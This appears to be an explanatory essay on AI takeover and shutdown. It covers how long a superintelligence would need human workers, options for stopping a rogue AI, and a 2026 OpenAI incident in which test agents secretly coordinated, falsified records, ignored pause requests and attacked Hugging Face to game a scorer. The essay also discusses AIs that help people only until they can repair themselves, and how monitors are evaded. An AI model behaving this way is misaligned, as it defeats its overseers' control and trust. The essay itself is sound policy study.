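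In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test for when AIs would no longer need people. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. The AIs would need robots to maintain their power supply and buildings, and eventually to mine raw materials and make new chips. Cotra points out that AIs might take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. To survive after killing everyone, however, they would have to be self-sufficient already or have a good prospect of becoming so in time.

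### What a data centre needs in a year

Consider a data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In a year it uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours.

A gas-fired power station that turned 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn about a million tonnes of gas to supply this. People have to drill for the gas, maintain the pipelines and overhaul the turbines. A solar farm needs no fuel, but it needs batteries for the night and repairs after storms. Robots already do some of the heavy work of building solar farms. *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) describes ten machines that drive nearly 1,000 steel beams into the ground each day at a solar site in Louisiana, which will help to power a Meta data centre. The panels and cables still have to be installed on top of these beams.

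Almost all of the electricity turns into heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 megajoules, so a data centre cooled only by evaporation would need about 13 million tonnes of water a year. Closed cooling systems use far less water, but their pumps and valves still wear out. Without cooling, the servers would overheat or shut down within minutes.

The chips would fail more gradually. If one in ten broke each year and nobody replaced any, nearly half would still work after seven years (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). An AI without human helpers would therefore need robots to maintain power and cooling from the start, but it could put off making chips for years. It could also take parts from other data centres, and the surviving power stations would have few other users to supply. So it could get rid of people before it had automated every job, as long as it was confident of surviving until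 it could automate the rest.

Making chips is probably the hardest part to automate. Factories turn very pure mined quartz into silicon wafers, then etch them with some of the most complicated machines in existence. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss how much of this work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of workers know things such as which settings keep one particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies have a strong commercial reason to train AIs on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could recover the rest by reading and experimenting. A superintelligence would presumably learn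 much faster than the people in Lee's example, but it would still have to wait for the results of each experiment, and an advanced chip takes months to make.

### Software is ahead of robots

Data-centre repair is one of the few steps with recent evidence. Meta has been testing two-armed robots on network cabling in Iowa since June 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relies on WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers, the robots still worked under supervision in August 2026 and were slower than human technicians. Meta is also testing a robotic arm that switches servers off and on, and machines in Ohio that take out and reinsert components. Its inventory robots have trouble with corners and loose cables, and their cameras can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the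 dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. One worker told WIRED that a successful cabling robot could eventually remove up to 80% of the work in some jobs, but Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, said there was still "no provable working solution".

Over much of the same period, AI got much better at work that people do entirely on a computer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the start. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score it gave for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index doesn't cover physical work, so even a score of 100% would not mean that an AI could change a pump. Physical work has lagged partly because a company can copy an improved program to every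 computer it owns but has to build every robot separately.

Better software could also make existing robots much more useful. Cotra thinks that humanoid robots do little useful work today mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If that is right, a superintelligence could put thousands of them to work as soon as it controlled them. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have a dense sense of touch and can grip an object firmly without crushing it, and human bodies heal cuts and can work for decades. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

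A robot workforce could survive frequent breakdowns if repairs took little labour. To maintain itself, each robot must work for more days between breakdowns than its repair takes in days of robot labour, including making the parts. If robots broke down after every seven days of work and each repair took one day of labour, they would have six-sevenths of their working time left for other jobs. If each repair took seven days, repairs would take up all their working time.

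Factories have so far mostly avoided needing robots with human abilities. Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person to carry the parts over or deal with a jam. This raises output without necessarily reducing the number of people the whole system needs. A factory that automated 99% of its work and then grew a hundredfold would employ as many people as before.

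A superintelligence might not have to build its own robots if it could take over those that people already use. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. These include self-driving vehicles and drones, which could block motorways or carry explosives to fuel tanks. Most such machines could wreck a power station far more easily than they could run one. The paper recommends giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, since a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid. It does not discuss another benefit of specialised robots, which is that an AI that seized them would still need people for everything they couldn't do.

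Vermeer and his colleagues also raise the possibility that people will come to depend on the robots. If robots had taken over most repair work by the time of an attack, too few trained people might be left to restore what it destroyed. A labor strike by technicians would also be much less effective if few of them remained.

### Helping people as insurance

Dependence on people might stop an AI from killing them, and it might also lead AIs to help them, even if no AI had planned to. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) explores this second possibility with a model that treats AIs as an evolving population. A lineage consists of copies that share software and infrastructure, and a generation is one cycle of training and use, lasting roughly three months to a year. Each copy either helps people or uses everything it earns to make more copies of itself. Helping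 takes a share c of a copy's earnings, so unhelpful copies multiply faster in normal times.

In each generation there is also a probability p that a fault, power failure or shutdown hits every copy in the lineage at once. People then restore only the copies that helped them. If people never made mistakes and AIs couldn't repair themselves, a lineage with no helpful copies would die out at the first such failure. A lineage in which every copy helped would survive, but more selfish rivals would outgrow it. The most successful lineage is a mixture, in which the helpful copies let it survive failures and the selfish ones let it grow faster.

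Growth compounds, so over many generations the winner is the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth. If f is the share of helpful copies, that average is

p log(hf) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf)),

where h and m are constants for growth after a failure and in normal times. The maximum is at f = p/c. With a 2% chance of failure and a cost of 10%, evolution would favour a lineage in which 20% of copies helped.

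People do make mistakes, and AIs may be able to repair themselves. Let s be the accuracy with which people direct their repairs: they restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Let a be the AIs' own capacity for repair as a fraction of what people can do. The favoured share then becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) / (2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. Both mistakes and self-repair give unhelpful copies protection they have not paid for. With the same p and c, no helping survives if people's accuracy is about 86% or lower, even when AIs can't repair themselves at all. Nor does any survive once AIs can do about 20% as much repair as people, even when people never make a mistake. Smaller weaknesses add up. At 95% accuracy and 10% self-repair, the favoured share is only about 4%.

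For humanity to survive, there has to be enough help to outweigh the harm done by unhelpful copies. Lo and Zhao assume that both effects grow as AIs become more numerous relative to people. Let b be the good that a unit of helpful activity does and d the harm done by a unit of unhelpful activity. If AIs' influence can grow without limit, the human population can keep growing only if

f > d / (b + d).

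When help does nine times as much good as unhelpful activity does harm, at least 10% of copies must help to prevent people's decline. That raises the accuracy people need from 86% to about 92% and halves the amount of self-repair AIs can have. When help does only twice as much good, a third of copies must help, which is more than the 20% that repairs alone can sustain in this example. Evolution would then favour some help for people, but too little to prevent their decline.

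The outcome in the model then depends on whether AIs can repair themselves. If they can't, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, so the number of AIs collapses too and people can recover. If AIs can repair themselves well enough to outgrow humanity without its help, people die out.

These figures assume that each copy acts independently. A superintelligence made of many copies might well coordinate them, and Lo and Zhao show that helping then becomes all or nothing. The conditions also become much harder to meet, as these calculations from their formulas show for p = 2% and c = 10%.

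| Condition | Accuracy people need if AIs can't repair themselves | Self-repair AIs can have if people make no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Some copies help | above 86% | below 20% |
| More than 10% of copies help | above 92% | below 10% |
| All copies act together and help | at least 99.4% | at most 0.6% |

People could make helping much more attractive by rewarding it in normal times as well. If the reward is worth a share B of a copy's usual earnings, evolution favours a lineage in which every copy helps when (2s − 1)B ≥ c. At 95% accuracy (s) and a cost of 10% (c), a reward of about 11% is enough. This gives some support to the hope of peace through trade, as long as people still have something to pay with.

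This is all theory, and nobody has observed AIs evolving in this way. Lo and Zhao describe the thresholds as theoretical conditions and say the quantities in their model are hard to estimate. When they drew values at random from wide ranges, enough copies helped in only 2.4% of cases, rising to 36.4% with a reward of 20%, but they warn against reading these figures as probabilities. Evolution could also be far too slow to matter. In their simulations of what happens after people lose control, the mixture took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to its final state, depending on the case. If each generation lasted three months, that would be 150 to 550 years.

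A superintelligence could work out the value of the insurance for itself, without evolution. It would have a reason to help people while it needed them for repairs, and to stop when it didn't. The AIs in Lo and Zhao's model do not plan. Even so, when they can invest in repairing themselves, and this protects them more than helping does for the same resources, the amount of helping that evolution favours drops straight to zero. An AI that plans might make the same investment in secret and keep helping until it could repair itself. The model is therefore better evidence about how long an AI has a reason to behave well than about whether it has come to care about anyone.

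### Months or decades

Cotra thinks AIs might be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will be within ten. Lee gives less than a 10% chance that this happens within twenty years, a median of fifty years, and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Both are forecasting from the present, and neither estimates how long it would take after a superintelligence appeared, which could be much shorter.

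Lee's main evidence is that machines spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the interview, he wrote about small delivery robots that seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well but still aren't everywhere, perhaps because the business isn't very profitable. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots. A superintelligence in control of an economy could avoid some of this delay by building robots at a loss and ignoring regulators. But it would still need factories, and at first it would need people to build them.

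How long a superintelligence would need people depends heavily on how fast robot production grows. If companies make 10,000 adequate humanoids this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 10 million in ten years (10,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1)). If they instead started at 2,500 a quarter and doubled output every quarter, they would reach the same total in three years. The growing supply of chips would let more AIs work on designing robots, but the chips would also need more power stations, cooling and repairs.

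A superintelligence might not need robots. Cotra suggests that it could direct laboratory research on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and that these might arrive before a robot economy. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find some such method, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. The possibility of such self-copying machines is the main reason to take seriously the idea that a superintelligence would need people for only months, but there is very little evidence about how hard they would be to develop.

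If an AI needed people for only six more months, they would have little to bargain with, because it could promise them anything and wait until it no longer needed them. If it needed them for thirty years, they would have time to discover what it wanted and to keep some essential work out of its reach. If they had a 5% chance each year of discovering its aims, their chance of discovering them would be under 3% over six months and about 79% over thirty years (1 − 0.95³⁰).

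People may themselves shorten the time a superintelligence would need them. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as quickly as they can, because automated work will be faster and cheaper. Each step would make business sense and leave the AI needing fewer people.

### Keeping a small workforce

An AI could stop needing most people long before it could do without all of them. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She asks whether later AIs could manage with millions of robots and a thousand unskilled workers who wore cameras and earpieces and did as they were told. Lee agrees that a society run this way would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thinks it would need tens of millions of people. The work is spread over the whole world. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential metal, somebody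 has to be there when the machinery jams.

The number of people an AI needs determines whether refusing to work for it can be effective. If it needs 10 million workers and only 12 million people have the skills, it will have too few once more than 2 million refuse, or about one in six. If it needs a thousand and can instruct anybody through an earpiece, one willing person in every eight million is enough. People could therefore lose almost all their bargaining power while the AI still needed some of them to stay alive.

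Pay would be the easiest way to keep such a workforce, at least at first. People already maintain data centres for a wage, and an AI with money could offer more. After a takeover, money would matter only if it could still buy things, but food, medicine and safety would be strong incentives. These would take little to provide. Ten years of dry food for a thousand people weighs about 2,500 tonnes, a small part of what one bulk carrier can hold.

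A superintelligence might hardly need to deceive people in many jobs. Engineers keep the grid running because homes and hospitals need it, and they would probably keep doing so if an AI used the same electricity. A general strike in the power industry would hurt people within hours. Refusing to make AI chips or service AI servers would harm the public much less, so it would be easier to sustain, but the AI would have more time to find replacements.

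Force is less reliable where the work takes skill. A technician can leave a connector slightly loose, and the fault may not appear for weeks. An AI that punished the only person who understood a machine would also harm itself. It could reduce both problems by testing every repair and training two people for each job. The earpieces would also help, since workers who only followed instructions would know less about how to do lasting damage and would be easier to replace.

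## Whether a superintelligence that had spread could be shut down

Refusing to work for an AI would stop it slowly at best, so people in a hurry would try to cut the power to the computers it runs on. They would have to do this in more than one place. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that today's leading models already run in several data centres at once. A superintelligence that expected people to switch it off would have a strong reason to run in many more.

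Michael Vermeer of RAND told Vox that people propose "wild options" for stopping a rogue AI without considering whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved. His paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) assesses three: nuclear explosions in space, a worldwide internet shutdown, and AIs built to fight the rogue one. He chose them because each might reach the whole world and the United States might be able to carry it out alone at short notice. He left out strikes on power stations and data centres, which he thought would be hard to carry out worldwide.

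Vermeer considers an AI that has spread around the world or soon will, poses an imminent threat to humanity, and may be able to keep running without human maintainers. His findings therefore apply to a late stage, when people have already lost much of their advantage. A shutdown would have a better chance against an AI that still needed people to repair its losses.

### Nuclear explosions in space

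People could try to destroy the AI's computers, or at least their power supply, by exploding a nuclear warhead in space. The explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse towards the ground. The first part of the pulse induces high voltages in anything that conducts electricity, and a slower part can wreck power lines and transformers.

At its strongest, the pulse produces a field of about 50,000 volts per metre, and a bigger bomb hardly increases this. Across a centimetre of metal, that is

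50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V,

which can be enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, which would leave only 50 volts, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks that large data centres may be especially well shielded. He doubts that anyone could find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

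One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets a weak pulse. The field exceeds three-quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so hitting a tenth of it this hard would take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The attackers would also have to space out the detonations, because the upper atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how much. If they knew where the AI's data centres were, they would need far fewer warheads, but they could probably just cut the power instead.

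The pulses would also disable the grids, telephones and computers that people need to stay alive and keep fighting. Vermeer argues that the attack would make sense only if it harmed the AI more than it harmed humanity's ability to respond. An AI with shielded robots and good backups might recover first. Other nuclear powers might retaliate, since a volley of American warheads would look like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met at once.

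### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI's copies to spread and act together. The copies would survive, though, so people would still have to find and remove them, and would have to organise the search without the internet.

The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks. If the companies that run its backbone all stopped directing traffic at the same moment, nearly all of it would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse such a sudden change. The American government could more easily disable the directory that turns the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the directory's central servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep their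 own copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The directory also exists mainly for people's convenience, so a capable AI might need it less than they do.

Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough. There are over a thousand exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the largest ten to twenty exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. He believes it would be physically impossible to cut everything off in time to matter. Doing so would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every government would have to agree.

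Spare connections make a region hard to isolate. If it has 20 links to the rest of the world and each attempt to cut one has a 95% chance of success, the chance of cutting them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 links, it is about 0.6%. Many links also belong to private companies or run by satellite, and each may fall under a different country's laws.

A partial internet shutdown could still slow an AI down, but Vermeer expects it would cause massive economic harm and serious harm to people's wellbeing unless they had prepared for it. Payments, traffic control, emergency services, factories and armed forces all use the internet.

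### AIs that fight AIs

Vermeer considers two kinds of program that people could release against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

The vermin would have to adapt faster than the AI could get rid of them. They would presumably slow down computers that hospitals and banks were using. Ideally people could switch the vermin off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the off switch and use it first, so Vermeer treats the switch as optional.

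A hunter/killer AI would have to be good at breaking into computers, strong enough to beat the rogue AI, and still under human control. Vermeer suspects that it could not be both strong enough and under control, because the restrictions that kept it obedient might also make it lose. Its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power, but this advantage would shrink if the rogue AI already had data centres of its own. A hunter able to defeat a superintelligence might well have to be one itself, and people would then be relying on a second superintelligence after losing control of the first.

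Vermeer still thinks these tools, though highly speculative, are more likely to work than the other two options. He suggests using all three in layers, with hunters first, an internet shutdown to stop the AI from spreading again, and nuclear pulses only as a last resort.

He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to reliably stop an AI that has spread around the world. He also concludes that countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis, so that they could respond quickly in many local and national efforts instead of one desperate global one. Because there may be no effective way to end such a crisis, he considers it all the more important to prevent one.

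### Containing an AI and getting rid of it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a fuller plan for what people could do once an AI was out of control. Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, peer reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the two papers are not entirely independent. He builds on the two cases in the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan for responding. If it is impossible, no response will help, so they can only prepare beforehand to prevent the situation.

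According to Gruetzemacher, an AI operating worldwide depends on at least five kinds of infrastructure: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and electricity generation and distribution. He lists them roughly in order of how much shutting each one down would harm people, with electricity the worst. He proposes three classes of response to a hostile AI.

| Class | What people would do | Harm from the response |
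|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch the AI more closely, isolate particular systems, or close a single data centre | Limited and local |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres, break up networks, disable robots | Economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Shut down electricity and production over wide areas | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people |

The move from one class to the next may not be gradual. An AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond two or three, so the response might have to jump from shutting down a single building to shutting down a large part of the world's computers.

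Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as AIs reacting to one another faster than people can follow. These would work like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, and people could reset them once they understood the problem. But a hostile AI adapts to what people do, so each measure against it has to stay in place until people have checked that the threat is gone.

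He calls this step threat neutralisation. Containment takes away an AI's freedom to act, but copies may survive on computers that are switched off or disconnected. If people restore power and networks while those copies remain, they return to roughly the situation they were in before. The AI may even be more dangerous, because it has learned from its first attempt.

As an illustration, imagine that an AI has left copies on a million computers, and that inspectors clean each computer with 99.999% reliability. On average they will miss ten copies, and their chance of missing none is

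0.99999¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.005%.

If the surviving copies then doubled in number every week, there would be more than a million again after 17 weeks.

People could be sure of success if they left the shutdown in place indefinitely or replaced all the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts they would do either unless the disaster had already come close to ending humanity. The AI would probably stay quiet, everyone would badly want the power back, and each extra week of searching would add to the harm from the shutdown. He thinks hunter/killer AIs might be more useful here than in the first emergency, since they can't immediately cut off what the rogue AI runs on.

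### Whether preparation can make recovery possible

Gruetzemacher's most hopeful claim is that preparation can make some otherwise impossible shutdowns possible, though still extremely costly. Like Vermeer and Heitzenrater, he would base safeguards on limits that no intelligence can overcome. For example, robots could have hardware that requires regular permission from a system people control. Large power stations could keep a manual shutdown mechanism and require two people to be physically present for a restart. Governments could also monitor the equipment used to engineer pathogens, since many takeover scenarios rely on engineered pathogens.

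Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, describes a similar proposal for chips. Under this 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, advanced AI chips would run only with a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would have to become much harder to tamper with, and countries would have to agree to put them in every such chip.

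These measures would help most while an AI still depended on people, because they would prolong that dependence. A robot workforce that stopped whenever people withheld permission would not make an AI self-sufficient. A manual switch at a power station would make it harder for an AI to seize the grid through software alone.

The claim is much harder to defend as a general one. Gruetzemacher wants experts to list every condition under which people could still regain control, and then to protect them all. A superintelligence might find one the experts had missed. His own examples assume that systems which are secure today would hold against a superintelligence, which is much of what is in dispute. He also accepts that a manual switch does not protect against persuasion, and that it is unclear who could manage such an ambitious project.

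He calls preparation politically easy compared with slowing AI down. That seems right for food stocks and data-centre circuit breakers, but doubtful for robots that stop unless they receive a permission signal, because an army would worry that a human enemy could block the signal. Many of the measures would also have limited effect unless most of the world adopted them.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* argues that if people could reliably stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm, they would also be safe from criminals, rogue states and companies that used one to seize power, and even freely available AI would no longer threaten humanity's existence. Such broad protection is an excellent reason to try, but its breadth also suggests that complete success would be very hard.

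So preparation could probably rescue some cases, especially early ones, but nobody could be sure beforehand which. There is a stronger argument for Gruetzemacher's other kind of preparation, which is to make a shutdown less harmful to people. He suggests that a given class of response becomes worthwhile when the damage from the AI reaches about the level of damage that the response would do. Leaders would also have to allow for doubt. Let q be the chance that the threat is real, r the chance that the shutdown works, L the deaths it would then prevent and C the deaths it would cause. Counting only deaths, a shutdown is worthwhile if

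q × r × L > C.

Suppose a worldwide power cut would kill 400 million people and an AI takeover would kill four billion. If the power cut had a 50% chance of stopping the takeover, leaders would need to be more than 20% sure of the threat to justify it. If the chance were only 5%, the power cut would not be justified even if they were certain. If stores of food and medicine reduced the deaths from the power cut to 40 million, the required confidence would fall to 2% in the first case and 20% in the second. Leaders who knew this would be more willing to cut the power, and an AI that expected them to do so would have more reason to hold back.

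### One data centre or the whole world

The same reasoning strongly favours acting early. Closing one data centre for an afternoon does so little harm that a small suspicion can justify it. Acting early is also far more likely to work. Suppose an AI starts in one data centre, the number of centres running it doubles every day, and people can shut down any one of them with 99% reliability. Within the first hour, their chance of stopping it completely is about 99%. After a week, they have to shut down 128 data centres, and the chance is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%.

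After its agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule for stopping dangerous activity early. Scribner reports that an AI monitors the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to anything that seems dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But monitoring misses some attacks. In an Anthropic test with 40 simulated attacks and ten trials, the monitors caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them.

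Early action becomes harder once an AI runs on computers that its developer does not control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of six possible responses. Someone has to detect the problem, then cut off the AI's network access and passwords. If that fails, the developer shuts down the model, or the operator shuts down the data centre. After that, authorities could force companies to disconnect the site from the internet and, finally, cut its electricity.

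They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI running on computers that people can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts another company's model into an agent and runs it on rented machines, and the agent uses those machines to break into hospitals and utilities. The company that made the model cannot stop it. If the firms involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is a court order.

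Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's power quickly, because grid rules do not foresee a sudden need to disconnect an industrial site, let alone because of harm its computers are doing thousands of miles away. By the time a court had ruled, the AI might be running elsewhere. Cutting the grid connection might not be enough anyway, since backup generators and batteries kept data centres running in two recent events.

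Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened, but the practical obstacles would remain. A model could run in many more places than could have trained it. Colgan and colleagues also warn that a shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A superintelligence could presumably do this unless people had confined it very well.

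A local shutdown therefore mainly defends against the AIs that come before a superintelligence, or against a superintelligence that people catch in its first hours. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without major new regulation, only the developers are likely to be able to stop a hostile AI before it spreads beyond one data centre.

### What governments had prepared by late 2026

In the United States, most preparations were still proposals. In July 2025, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies did not agree on which warning signs to look for.

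The events at OpenAI prompted interest in Congress. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AIs to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines this as an AI carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. That definition is far broader than the Safety Report's and would cover many incidents that a company could end in minutes. This would let officials act early, but it would also give them power over many ordinary failures.

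California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations in November that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit how far companies let AIs design their own successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). A day later, three members of Congress outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

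On 23 November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* noted that neither California's plan nor the SAFE AI Act was law, and that the published summaries of both did not specify what evidence would justify an order. It warned that a power to order a shutdown is of little use if nobody has tested the procedure or worked out what else would stop working. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, also find it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. Colgan and colleagues add that the proposals they examined focus on who should give the order and neglect how to carry it out.

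The president's position made a federal law less likely. Scribner reports that Donald Trump has said of dangerous AIs that people will "always have something to stop them". But Kornbluh, a critic of the administration, writes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) that Trump also said the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

All these proposals would mainly help with an AI that a known company runs on known computers. A global shutdown would also require agreements with other countries and ways to keep people alive while the power was off. Researchers have studied how to feed everyone after a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher writes that no state has acted on their findings.

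## Whether people would notice in time and act together

However well prepared a shutdown is, someone has to order it, and people would first have to notice that an AI had turned against them and agree on what was happening. The incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a discouraging precedent because it went on for about two months even though several employees saw signs of it.

### Warning signs that nobody put together

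In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It meant each agent to work alone. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

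The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. They could already get the answers by cheating, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them, and they hoped to find clues about the scorer there. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its version of the test made no such check.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the agents earlier. The agents began leaving one another messages on 12 May, during training, and a team at the company noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the security team repaired a system that the agents had overloaded, and happened to wipe their messages.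 The people leading the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and by 8 July the agents were leaving messages again.

Each of these signs could have looked minor by itself. Suppose that one run in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a given warning sign appears in 99% of dangerous runs and 1% of harmless ones. Someone who sees one sign should put the chance of danger at only about 0.1%, because harmless runs are so much more common. Someone who sees three independent signs in the same run should put it at

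(10⁻⁵ × 0.99³) / (10⁻⁵ × 0.99³ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 0.01³) ≈ 91%.

Three employees who saw one sign each and never compared notes could all reasonably go back to work.

Better communication within the company and stronger safeguards, which OpenAI had deliberately reduced for the test, would have helped. But these agents were also fairly easy to catch. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some of them, mostly in small and obvious trials, and that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents could easily have tried to fool people if they had been focused on that. She doubts there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

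Cotra also thinks the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. These are one investigator's judgements, and the incident is limited evidence for them. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they had plans for the world beyond it. They were also clumsy. OpenAI describes agents that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. A superintelligence would hide and organise better, but people who had learned from 2026 might also be watching more closely.

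People would probably need AIs to do much of the watching. The records were so long that METR's investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out.

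### Working out who the enemy is

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face, still unaware that the agents were OpenAI's own. OpenAI found out on 20 July. Both companies wanted to know the truth and nobody had died, so four days of confusion did little harm. Governments might have less time to make a much more serious decision.

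*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about such a decision, called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran it four times in 2025, each time with 11 to 14 current or former American officials and policy analysts. They played the National Security Council members who advise the president in a crisis. In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible.

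The players' preferred response depended on who was responsible, and the responses were incompatible. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. It would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help, so if they guessed wrong, they could lose the ally they needed most.

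In the second half, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively by then. All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing that the two governments had set up before the crisis. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the networks they would have to use to coordinate. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public but could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

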